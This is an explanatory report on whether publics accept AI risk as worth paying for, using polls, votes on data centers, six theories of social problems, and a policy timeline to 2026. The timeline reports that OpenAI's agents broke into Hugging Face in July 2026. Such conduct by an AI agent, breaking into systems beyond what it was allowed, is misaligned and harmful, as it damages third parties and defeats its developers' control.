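# Whether communities accept AI risk as a problem worth spending resources on

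## What it means to accept AI risk as a problem worth paying for

In the autumn of 2026, large majorities of Americans told pollsters they were worried about artificial intelligence (AI). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Yet in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, only about 1% named technology as the country's top problem that September. On November 3, voters chose new limits on data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems, in 40 of the 41 local measures that National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) tallied.

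AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from AI systems, ranging from fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. A community accepts it as a problem worth paying for when its members give up something they value to reduce it, or back leaders who do so on their behalf. Polls, votes and budgets are all evidence of whether a community accepts the problem in this sense, but they measure different things, so the three figures above can all be true.

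### Awareness, concern, priority, commitment

People often conflate four steps when they argue publicly about AI. Awareness is knowing that a danger exists, or at least that some people say it does. Concern is saying that the danger is worrying or serious, without comparing it to other problems. Priority is the rank a person or government gives the problem relative to others. Commitment is giving up something of value to address the problem, such as money, income, time or a vote.

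*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, similarly distinguishes what people think about AI from how they feel about it and how they act. It warns that thoughts and feelings do not translate directly into action. The review also describes a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI, from studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. The vast majority of the public opinion questions concern what people know or believe, and far fewer concern what they feel or do, so there is most evidence about the early steps of acceptance and little about commitment.

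A person can stop at any of them. Ruth, an invented example, does the billing at a clinic in a small Ohio town. She has used a chatbot, but she has never heard anyone argue that AI systems might escape human control. If a pollster asks her about it, she will still answer, quite possibly "somewhat concerned", because she has just learned of the danger from the question.

Suppose she then reads about it and the idea unsettles her. She now says "very concerned" and means it. When the next caller asks what the country's biggest problem is, she says grocery prices. Her two answers are consistent, and plenty of real people are in her position. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that half of American adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, while 73% were very concerned about the price of food and consumer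 goods.

Next the clinic buys software that drafts the bills, and AI moves to the top of Ruth's list. She may still do nothing about it. She votes based on taxes and schools, as she always has. She gives no money, since fifty dollars from her would hardly slow anything. She keeps quiet about the data center planned outside town because the council has promised to use the tax revenue to repair the school roof. She reaches commitment only if she gives the fifty dollars, spends her evenings at zoning hearings, or votes for a candidate she otherwise dislikes.

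The steps need not come in order, though, which explains a good part of the puzzle. Ruth could vote to ban the data center without ranking AI at all. *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), by the Cincinnati radio station WVXU, describes residents who already face tough financial choices and fear what they will have to cut if electricity bills keep climbing. For such a voter, the top problem is the cost of living, and the ballot measure is a chance to do something about it.

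Measured acceptance also depends on how the question is asked. A ballot measure asks voters to approve or reject one proposal without comparing it to other problems. Gallup (2026) interviewers ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and record whatever comes to mind. If everyone ranked a problem fifth, measures to address it could pass in every local referendum even though few people would name it in response to Gallup's question.

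### Who bears the harm and who pays

An affected community here means a group that would bear the harm or the cost of preventing it. It can be as small as a township or as large as a nation, and one person can belong to several.

National publics are the largest communities with a common government, and they pay the taxes and live under the rules. Workers are another community, most obviously in occupations where software can do a growing share of the tasks. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. Parents have a stake through children who confide in chatbots or whose classmates use AI to make fake images of them. Towns that host data centers live with the noise and the demand for power and water, and may also collect taxes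 from them.

People outside the countries that build AI are the easiest to leave out. A catastrophe would reach them just as surely, but they have no vote on the rules that bind the developers. Researchers also know less about their opinions. Dreksler and colleagues call the Global South starkly underrepresented in surveys on AI. AI risk would have strong competition from other problems there. According to Semafor's *Economic worries top list of world's concerns, report finds* (2026), Gallup polled 107 countries in 2025 and found that people most often named economic troubles as their country's top problem, with work and unemployment second.

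The definition covers both harm and cost because the two often fall on different people. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the American opposition to data centers back to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution around a facility belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The neighbors lived with the pollution, while customers all over the country benefited from the computing. With cleaner equipment, the neighbors would have had cleaner air, and the company and its customers would have paid for it. The two groups could easily disagree about whether the problem is worth the money.

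A town that turns a data center away gives up all the local tax revenue. Its residents get a quieter neighborhood, but they may get little relief on their electricity bills. WVXU reports that data centers raise electricity prices across Ohio, where developers have more than 200 projects planned or under construction. If prices rise statewide, keeping one data center out of town will do little for the town's bills.

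The more people a danger threatens, the smaller the share of the benefit that goes to whoever pays to reduce it. A country that makes its AI developers slow down bears the lost income itself, but any gain in safety is shared with everyone alive and with future generations. That gain may shrink if a rival country doesn't slow down. Economists call this a free-rider problem because each party has a reason to let the others pay. A public could therefore be fully convinced of the danger and still refuse to pay to reduce it, so refusal is weak evidence of disbelief.

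### Present harms and catastrophic risk

"AI risk" covers both present harms and catastrophic risk. Present harms, such as job loss, fraud, harm to children and pollution from data centers, are already happening or close to happening. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or human extinction, or permanently escapes human control. A community can accept one as a problem and dismiss the other.

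The campaigns against data centers were mostly about present harms. National Law Review lists local worries about power, water, noise and land use, which people can have without believing that AI might one day disobey its developers. Angela Huffman, the president of the group Farm Action, helped organize the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that she thinks the industry has not properly considered the interests of the places where it builds, but that she does not oppose AI or development in general.

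People can worry about one harm from AI without worrying about another. A programmer who thinks there is a fair chance that AI kills everyone may not object to a nearby data center, and may consider a dispute about its fan noise beside the point. Someone who has just lost a job to software may feel the same way about talk of extinction.

Catastrophic risk also covers more than one worry. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instruction.) These worries need different remedies, because keeping dangerous tools away from criminals does nothing to stop a system that acts against its developer's wishes.

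All this limits what a general question about AI can establish. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of Americans held that view. Respondents may have been thinking of their jobs, their children's homework, or human extinction, so the figure measures unease but not which danger they would pay to reduce.

A measure aimed at one danger can affect the other by accident. If enough towns refused data centers, companies might have to train new AI systems more slowly, which some people who fear catastrophe would welcome. But companies might build elsewhere instead, since the underlying demand is as strong as before, according to National Law Review. In either case, it would be a mistake to count a vote for lower bills as acceptance of catastrophic risk as a problem.

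### What there is to spend

The resources at stake are more various than money in a public budget:

- Taxes, which can pay for inspectors, government testing of AI systems and research on making them safer.
- Donations to campaigns and research groups, along with unpaid time. Gathering signatures for a ballot measure takes a lot of evenings.
- Higher prices, when developers pass the cost of testing or delay on to their customers.
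- Slower growth, if useful systems arrive later than they otherwise would.
- Forgone local revenue, when a town turns away a data center and the taxes and wages that would have come with it.
- Officials' time. A city council or a legislature that spends a session on AI has less of it left for housing and roads.

People notice some of these costs much more readily than others. A new tax shows up on a bill, but nobody receives a statement of the income they lost because a product came out a year late, so slower growth is easy to endorse in the abstract. A Quinnipiac University poll found 86% in favor of independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but the question gave no figure for what the slowdown would cost.

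Forgone local revenue is also hard to measure because the two sides count it differently. In a study reported by WVXU, the research foundation of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which favors data centers, put investment in them across the state at $40 billion through 2030. Most of that money would go to buildings and machines. A town that rejects a data center gives up the tax and wages that would be left after any tax breaks for the developer, and such breaks were among Huffman's complaints. A voter who expects little to be left would not see voting no as much of a loss.

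Higher prices are even harder to interpret, because they can be the harm as well as the cost of preventing it. Customers might pay more for an AI service that its developer has tested properly. In Ohio, however, higher electricity prices were one of the main objections to data centers. A resident who expects a ban to hold her bill down sees it as a saving, so it is doubtful that she is making a sacrifice, even if her town is. The ballot results are therefore weaker evidence of commitment than their margins suggest.

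### What people say and what they do

Economists divide evidence about what people value into stated preferences, which are what people say in a survey they would choose or pay, and revealed preferences, which are what their actual choices show. People may not pay the amount they name in a survey. Their actual choices may not show their motives or how much they value options that nobody has offered them.

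Survey answers and votes agree on data centers. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans oppose building one near them, and in November most towns with measures on the ballot voted against data centers too. But the votes don't show how much electricity bills, noise or distrust of large technology companies mattered to each voter. A vote is also an imperfect case of revealed preference. One ballot rarely decides a result, so a person can use it to express a feeling while giving up almost nothing, which she can't do when she pays for something.

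Revealed preferences about catastrophic risk are scarce because households can't buy a small reduction in the chance of human extinction. Donations and government budgets provide some evidence, but mainly about the few people who decide them. For everyone else, researchers have to rely largely on what people say, including their answers about willingness to pay, which is the most a person would give up for a stated reduction in risk.

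Neither kind of evidence settles whether the danger is real, because a community's acceptance of a risk, or indifference to it, also depends on events and on whatever else is going wrong. In the month after the attacks of September 11, 2001, 46% of Americans named terrorism as their top concern. By August 2026, fewer than 1% did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). The threat may well have changed over those 25 years, but these two figures don't measure that change, since a danger can also move down the list when another problem, such as the price of fuel, gets worse.

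Public judgment probably deserves more weight on AI harms that people can observe directly. People who live beside a data center can hear it and read their electricity bills, although the bills alone don't show how much of an increase is due to data centers. Nobody has seen an AI system permanently escape human control. The case for expecting it rests on technical arguments that specialists disagree about, and a large majority in a poll adds very little evidence for either side.

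## Theories of how a danger becomes a public problem

Whether a community treats a danger as a problem, and whether it pays to reduce it, depends on more than the size of the danger. Six theories published between 1965 and 1988 explain some of the other factors, though none is about AI. Five concern how people come to notice, fear or act on a danger. The oldest, Mancur Olson's, explains why people who agree about a danger and the need to act may still not contribute money.

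### Who decides that a condition is a problem

Herbert Blumer, an American sociologist, argued in *Social Problems as Collective Behavior* (1971) that his colleagues had misunderstood their subject. They treated a social problem as a harmful condition that an expert could find by studying society closely enough. But harm and recognition often come apart. Poverty, Blumer noted, nearly vanished from American sociology in the 1940s and came back later, although the poor had been there all along. In his view a condition becomes a social problem only when a society defines it as one, and the defining happens in five stages:

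1. Emergence. Some people describe a condition as harmful and others begin to listen. Most conditions never get this far.
2. Legitimation. The claim becomes respectable enough for newspapers, churches, civic groups and legislators to discuss it. A claim that fails here looks trivial or cranky, whatever its merits.
3. Mobilization of action. Supporters and opponents argue about what the problem is and what to do. People with something to lose play it down, and others exaggerate it.
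4. Formation of an official plan. Officials decide, usually after bargaining, what the government will do. In doing so they also fix the official version of what the problem is.
5. Implementation. The people who carry out the plan change it as they go, and groups that stand to lose by it try to weaken it or turn it to their own use.

The harms grouped under AI risk can be at different stages at the same time. A town that has banned data centers has already reached the stage of an official plan. For catastrophic risk, legitimation is probably the hard step, because anyone who raises the subject at a council meeting risks being dismissed as repeating science fiction. If Blumer is right, acceptance should jump when respected scientists, clergy or officials endorse the worry, even if nobody has learned anything new about the technology. It would count against his theory if acceptance instead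 followed measured harm, such as yearly losses to AI-assisted fraud, regardless of who endorsed the worry.

The last stage matters for anyone who counts laws as evidence of commitment. A legislature could pass a strict AI safety law but fund only four inspectors to enforce it. By Blumer's reasoning, that level of staffing would be better evidence of what the community accepts than the text of the law.

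An official response does not necessarily end the complaints. *Social Problems* (1973), by the sociologists Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse, describes a sequence in which groups complain about a condition, an official agency responds, and the complaints return because people are dissatisfied with the response. For example, residents who get a hearing about a data center but think it was a sham have a grievance against the council as well as the developer.

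Stage models are hard to refute, though. Blumer set no time limit for any stage, so catastrophic risk could spend twenty years on the edge of respectability without embarrassing him. His stages are most useful as a way to locate a dispute. (The community readiness model, a later scale of how prepared a town is to act, has a similar use.)

### Why attention fades

Blumer wrote more about how problems rise than about how they fall. *Up and down with ecology*, by the economist Anthony Downs (1972), examines how they fall. Downs wrote that American attention rarely stays on one domestic issue for long, even when an important problem remains unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle.

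The cycle Downs described starts before the public cares, when a few experts or interest groups are already alarmed. Conditions are usually worse then than when public interest peaks, as Downs said of racism, poverty and malnutrition. Then a series of dramatic events, or some less obvious cause, brings on "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". People are frightened but confident that the country can fix the problem soon without changing fundamentally.

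Public attitudes shift when people learn that solving the problem would take a lot of money and require sacrifices from large groups. The sacrifices are needed because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of people. For example, cars cause smog, but people keep buying them because they like getting around. Interest then declines so gradually that hardly anyone notices. Some people get discouraged, others find the subject too threatening to think about, and others get bored. By this time, the public is usually becoming alarmed about a newer problem.

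After that, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest. It doesn't return to where it began, because the agencies and programs founded at the peak almost always survive. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which came out of the War on Poverty and still existed after poverty had faded as a national issue. Many of its programs worked, though they had far less money than was needed to reduce poverty decisively.

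In a Quinnipiac poll, a large majority said they wanted safety standards even if these slowed AI development. If the cycle applies to AI, these people may not yet have realized what they would have to give up, and their support should shrink as the sacrifices become specific. If support stayed high for years after most people had a fair idea of those sacrifices, the central step in the theory would be wrong for AI.

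Downs expected only some problems to go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, while the arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful few. They are also not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Noise and pollution from data centers fit this description well, because they harm the few people who live nearby while customers everywhere benefit. Catastrophic risk fits less well because it threatens everyone. But nobody is suffering from it yet, so people aren't reminded of it in daily life. Attention to it therefore depends on excitement, which is high when the danger is new and may fade if nothing happens for a few years.

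He also allowed that some issues could move through the cycle slowly. According to *All the Leaves Are Brown* in the Claremont Review of Books, he expected the environment to outlast most issues. This was partly because people could see pollution, it threatened nearly everyone, the public could blame a small group of wealthy polluters, and new technology could remove much of the pollution. AI shares some of these advantages. A handful of rich companies build the most capable systems, and the public can easily blame them. But people cannot see a future loss of control, and specialists disagree about whether any technical fix would work.

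*The Green Bubble*, by Nordhaus and Shellenberger, cites polls in which the share of Americans who called the environment a "top priority" fell from 56% in January 2008 to 41% in January 2009. The drop may reflect a growing sense of what a cleaner environment would cost, as the cycle predicts, but the financial crisis hit in the same twelve months, and the arrival of a worse problem explains it at least as easily.

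### Competition for limited space

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for. Whether a problem rises or falls therefore depends partly on which other problems are competing for attention at the same time.

The competition takes place in what they called public arenas, which include legislatures, courts, the news, films, churches and private foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can handle at a time. Maratea explains in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* that a newspaper has limited columns, a congressional committee can hold a limited number of hearings, and a foundation has limited money to give away. Most problems therefore don't get a place in these arenas, including some that deserve one.

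A problem is more likely to enter an arena if advocates can present it dramatically and if they keep finding fresh angles, because an audience that hears the same warning too often stops listening. It also helps if the problem has backing from political and economic interests, fits the routines of the particular arena, and connects to a broad preoccupation in the culture. A problem that succeeds in one arena tends to spread to others, since the people who run them watch each other.

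Geels and Penna (2015) summarize the resulting hierarchy of problems. A few have "celebrity status". A larger number get some attention, with professionals, activists and interest groups working to keep them alive, while most stay at the margins. AI is clearly past the margins, but its position varies by venue. It can fill the technology pages even when few people name it in answer to Gallup's question about the top problem. Hilgartner and Bosk's model allows for this unevenness, unlike a model of a single national cycle.

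The model also bears on a long-running dispute among people who worry about AI over whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms or the reverse. If a legislature holds only one hearing on AI this session, the two topics compete for it. But a hearing about chatbots and children might also help legislators learn whom to call about extinction risk. Hilgartner and Bosk include both competition and spillover in their theory but don't say which is stronger. They did expect problems to return repeatedly in redefined forms, so the same unease about AI might appear as a worry about jobs one year and about electricity the next.

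Maratea found that blogs, which anyone could publish, widened access to public debate in the 2000s, particularly for outsiders without connections to policymakers. But attention remained scarce because readers had no more time than before. Almost 90% of blogs got fewer than 100 hits a day, and even a claim that did well on a prominent blog usually needed the mainstream press to pick it up before the wider public noticed. An argument about AI could thus circulate online for years among people who found it convincing without becoming a public problem.

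Events can move a problem ahead of others competing for public attention. Maratea draws on the sociologist Sheldon Ungar, who found that claims do best when they "piggyback" on dramatic real events, and that audiences become less receptive once concern about the event eases. Advocates who warn of AI disasters therefore depend on events they can't plan and presumably don't want to happen.

Counting newspaper stories would test the competition model. In a newspaper of fixed size, more stories about AI should mean fewer about some other problem, and a war or a recession should reduce coverage of AI even if the technology is advancing as fast as ever. If coverage of AI held steady through a severe recession without any dramatic new developments in AI, carrying capacity would matter less than Hilgartner and Bosk supposed.

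### From attention to a decision

Getting a law passed takes more than attention. The political scientist John Kingdon spent the late 1970s interviewing people in and around the American federal government about health and transportation policy, to learn why the government takes up an idea when it does. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that flow largely independently.

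In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should act on. This may happen because a statistic gets worse, the people running a program report trouble, or a focusing event such as a plane crash forces officials to pay attention. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists draft, criticize and revise for years whether or not anyone in power is interested. The proposals that survive are technically feasible, affordable, and acceptable to the people who would have to adopt them. The political stream includes the national mood, the balance of organized interests, and elections that change who holds office.

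Major change becomes likely when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window, and it often closes quickly. People he called policy entrepreneurs have a proposal ready and wait for a window. They may even start with a solution and look for a problem to attach it to.

Kingdon's theory implies that after a serious AI accident, a legislature would probably pass whatever proposal was ready, which could be a disclosure bill written for a different danger. It also implies that drafting rules in a quiet year isn't wasted effort. A string of major AI laws that passed without a ready-made proposal, or despite a hostile political mood, would be evidence against the theory. Historians tend to identify a window for legislation after a law has passed, so a fair test would require someone to announce that a window was open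 before the vote and accept the result.

Good Authority's *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities* reports a study of American domestic policy since 1945 that combined data on the public and media agendas with 268 scholarly histories of policy. Significant new laws, executive orders, agency rules and court decisions were no more likely when the public considered an issue the country's most important problem than at other times. Coalition building within government mattered more, and outside pressure usually failed to shift it. Advocates of action on AI therefore needn't be discouraged that so few people name AI as the top problem, but they shouldn't expect a law to follow automatically if many more do.

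Changes to federal organizations do seem to follow public attention. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested Downs's idea against these changes and found that they peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. The two findings are compatible if creating or rearranging an office takes fewer allies than passing a major law, as it probably does. A new AI office might then be evidence that the public was worried, but weak evidence that the government had committed much to the problem.

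### Which dangers frighten people

None of these theories explains why some dangers alarm people so much more than others that kill as many. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed a decade of research on this question in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on qualities such as how new each was and whether those exposed could control it. Many of the ratings were correlated, so statistical analysis could reduce them to two main dimensions.

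Slovic described two factors in how people perceive risk. The first, dread risk, is high when people dread a hazard and see it as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. The second, unknown risk, is high when people can't observe the harm, the harm would be delayed, and the hazard is new to them and to science. Nuclear power was high on both. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts, whose rankings followed yearly deaths much more closely, ranked it twentieth.

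Dread was the best predictor of laypeople's judgments. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Unfamiliarity predicted their judgments less well, but Slovic thought it affected how they interpreted accidents. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, yet it led to stricter rules and heavy costs for the industry because people took it as a sign that the technology was out of control.

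AI has no single place on such a map. The placements here are judgments from Slovic's definitions, not survey ratings:

- Catastrophic loss of control belongs in the far corner, near nuclear weapons on dread and well beyond them on the unknown, since nobody has observed it and science has little experience of it.
- Fraud with AI tools is fairly new, but the harm is familiar, it strikes people one at a time, and victims notice it when the money is gone. It should score low on dread and perhaps in the middle on the unknown.
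- Job loss is familiar too. It seldom kills, but workers can't control it and many would call it unfair, so it probably causes more dread than fraud.
- Data centers are visible and audible. What raises them on the dread dimension is that neighbors didn't choose them and see the benefits go elsewhere.

Slovic's work therefore predicts strong support for regulating AI systems that might escape control. It also predicts that a small incident could have large political effects if people read it as a warning of worse to come. If people rated loss of control as dreadful and catastrophic but wanted no more regulation of it than of a household appliance, that would count against the theory. An alarming incident that changed nobody's mind would be weaker evidence against it, because the press might have ignored the incident.

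The ratings measure concern but not priority. They also don't show how daily use changes people's view of an unfamiliar hazard. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may begin to find AI less strange, which might make her less afraid of future systems that have little in common with the chatbot.

### Why people who want a protection may not pay for it

A public that recognizes a danger, fears it and can name a remedy might be expected to help pay for that remedy. *Environment beyond easy answers*, from an early issue of High Country News, said that if the environment was as high a priority as polls suggested, people should have been willing to share the cost, but that regrettably they weren't. The complaint assumes that people who value something will pay for it.

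The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of the free-rider problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that self-interested members of a large group won't provide a good that everyone can enjoy without contributing, even if they all want it, unless something compels them to contribute or separately rewards them for it.

Suppose a town of 10,000 people has a water system that runs on AI software. An independent inspector would make the system safer at a cost of $200,000, and each resident values that protection at $100. Together they value it at $1 million, five times its cost. If each resident paid $20 to cover the inspector, each would be $80 better off.

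Now the town asks for donations. Ruth considers giving her full $100 toward the $200,000 cost. If inspection increases in proportion to the money raised, her gift buys 0.05% of the protection, which is worth five cents to her. The town as a whole gets $500 worth of safety, nearly all of which goes to other people. If instead the inspector comes only when the fund reaches $200,000, her gift matters only if it brings the total up to that amount. Even a $20 gift would then be in her own interest only if it had more than a one-in-five chance of doing so, and with thousands of donors the chance would be tiny. Her neighbors can reason the same way, so the fund may well fail even though nobody in town doubts the danger.

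The calculation changes if Ruth cares about her neighbors. She would give the $100 if she valued a dollar of benefit to someone else at a little over 20 cents. Olson's result assumes self-interest, and people are often more generous than that. John Ledyard's 1995 survey of laboratory experiments on shared goods found that people typically contributed about half of what would have been best for the group, though contributions fell as they played again. Many groups that campaign on the environment or human rights also rely on donations. Olson's theory is therefore too strong as a law of behavior, but it is still a good reason to expect donations to fall well short of what people think a protection is worth.

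Towns have several ways around the difficulty.

A tax is the simplest solution. The town charges all 10,000 residents $20, so nobody can benefit from the inspection without paying. Residents do have to trust the council to spend the money on an inspector.

Matching helps less than fundraisers tend to imply. If a wealthy donor adds a dollar to each of Ruth's, her $100 brings her ten cents of protection instead of five. For her to break even on self-interest alone, the donor would have to add $1,999 for every dollar she gave. A match among the residents would be more effective. If each of the other 9,999 gave a dollar whenever Ruth did, her dollar would raise $10,000 and bring her $5 worth of protection. But someone would have to enforce the agreement, which would make it effectively a tax. Residents could also pledge $20 each on condition that everyone else did. Every pledge would then be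 decisive, but a single resident could block the plan by refusing.

In a binding vote, Ruth votes on whether everyone should pay $20, so she no longer has to fear being the only one who does. She can refuse to donate and still vote for the tax without contradicting herself. Votes on a shared charge are therefore usually better evidence of what people want than donations are, at least when the charge is real and voters know its size.

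Votes have their own flaw because they count how many people support a measure, not how much it is worth to them. Suppose 4,000 residents value the inspector at $250 each and the other 6,000 don't value it at all. The total is still $1 million, but the measure loses by 6,000 to 4,000. If instead 6,000 residents value it at $25 each and the rest at nothing, the measure passes even though the total is $150,000, less than the cost.

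Olson's reasoning also predicts who will organize. A few AI companies each have a great deal to lose from strict rules, so each has reason to lobby. The public has more at stake in total, but that stake is spread over millions of people. Residents fighting a single data center fall in between, because they are few enough to know one another and notice who doesn't take part. Voluntary payments should be rarest for catastrophic risk. Large and lasting donations from ordinary households, with nothing offered in return, would be the clearest evidence against that last prediction.

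### The determinants that the theories name

Most of the conditions that favor acceptance come directly from one or two of these six theories. Trust in the spender is an exception, because none of the theories makes it a central cause. Its importance follows from Blumer's warning about what happens to official plans and from Olson's solution, which relies on compulsion.

The theories also conflict over visibility. In Hilgartner and Bosk's account, advocates need drama that an audience can see, whereas in Slovic's ratings a harm that nobody can observe counts as more unknown, and so potentially more alarming. The two are mostly compatible if people fear invisible dangers when asked about them but think about visible ones the rest of the time. Polls would then show high concern about catastrophic risk but give it low priority.

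| Determinant | Where it comes from | How it applies to AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Hilgartner and Bosk on drama; Kingdon on focusing events | High for data centers and fraud; low for loss of control unless an incident reveals it |
| Personal stake | Downs on how many people suffer; Olson on each person's share of the benefit | Strong for neighbors of data centers and exposed workers; thinly spread for catastrophic risk |
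| Someone to blame | Downs on wealthy polluters | A few large developers are easy to name, though their customers also benefit |
| A workable remedy | Kingdon's policy stream | A town can refuse a building permit; remedies for loss of control are less certain |
| Trust in the spender | Implied by Blumer on implementation and Olson on compulsory payment | Depends on whether people expect an agency or council to spend the money as promised |
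| Competing problems | Hilgartner and Bosk on carrying capacity; Downs on newer issues | Prices, war or recession can displace AI even if the danger grows |

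## How AI risk entered public debate and government agendas, 2014 to 2026

Specialists warned about catastrophic risk from AI for almost a decade before governments treated it as their responsibility. The table lists the main turning points since 2014 and the decisions that followed.

| Date | What happened | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; researchers sign a first open letter | Donors fund research |
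| March 2023 | A second letter asks for a six-month pause | No major developer pauses |
| May 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign a statement on extinction | Nothing directly |
| November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park, England | They sign a declaration; Britain and the US set up testing institutes |
| September 2024 | SB 1047, a safety bill, reaches California's governor | He vetoes it |
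| February 2025 | Governments meet in Paris | The US and Britain decline to sign the declaration |
| July 2025 | Congress considers a ban on state AI laws | The Senate removes it, 99 to 1 |
| September–December 2025 | California and New York enact safety laws | President Trump orders officials to challenge state AI laws |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into the company Hugging Face | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some work |
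| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | They promise audits, voluntarily |
| December 2026 | Congress has three strong safety bills before it | It has passed none of them |

### A specialists' worry, 2014 to 2022

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and that its makers might not get a second chance to correct it. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, published an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial. The letter was easy to sign because it did not require AI developers to stop any of their work. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed it, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for grants.

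A White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should have little impact on current policy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, records no AI laws in the G20 countries for 2016 and only five witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017. In Blumer's terms, AI risk had emerged as a problem but was not yet respectable.

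### Two letters and a summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and millions had used it within months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another letter, asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, for at least six months. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Musk. No major developer stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. Three years later, Senator Bernie Sanders complained that there had been no pause, no international treaty and no serious debate in Congress about the existential threat, Kashmir Reader reported.

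In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did prominent scientists. The statement did not specify what resources the problem should receive. More than two years later, in January 2026, Lord Fairfax quoted it to the House of Lords, according to Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026).

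Governments responded within months. On October 30, President Biden signed an order that required developers of advanced models to report to the government. Two days later, ministers and company heads met at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the US set up institutes to test new models.

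Newspapers were covering AI more often and more anxiously. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to detect words about danger, such as "risk" and "harm", in articles from before and after ChatGPT's release. The share of articles containing such words rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and writers more often mentioned "AI risks" without specifying any. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), which used hand-coded Swedish articles, found a sharp rise in articles about short-term risks and a smaller rise in articles about long-term ones. Most of the articles had no central argument about risk. Much of the new attention in 2023 therefore went to dangers other than the one the letters were about.

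### Second thoughts, 2024 and 2025

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. Under the bill, developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

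The federal government changed direction in January 2025, when Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. At the Paris summit the next month, Vice President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. By Stanford HAI's count, sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the US and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text did too little on national security and global governance, so its refusal is poor evidence that it had stopped worrying about AI risk.

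Republicans in Congress then tried to use a clause in a budget bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the clause on July 1, but that margin overstates the opposition. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the clause in the Senate, voted against it after a compromise collapsed. Opponents also had many reasons, including protecting state laws on child safety and consumer protection, so concern about catastrophic risk may have influenced few of the 99 votes.

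Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. It requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but does not require them to hire auditors, which SB 1047 would have done. New York's RAISE Act, with similar reporting duties, followed in December. In the first half of 2026, less than two years after the veto, Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of the most powerful models, according to *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026) by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advises legislators who write such bills.

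States legislated on AI under pressure from Washington. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes Trump's executive order of December 2025, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband money from states whose laws it found onerous. The order exempted laws on child safety and data centers. State legislators moved toward those two subjects in 2026, probably in part because such laws were less likely to face a federal challenge.

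### Counting attention

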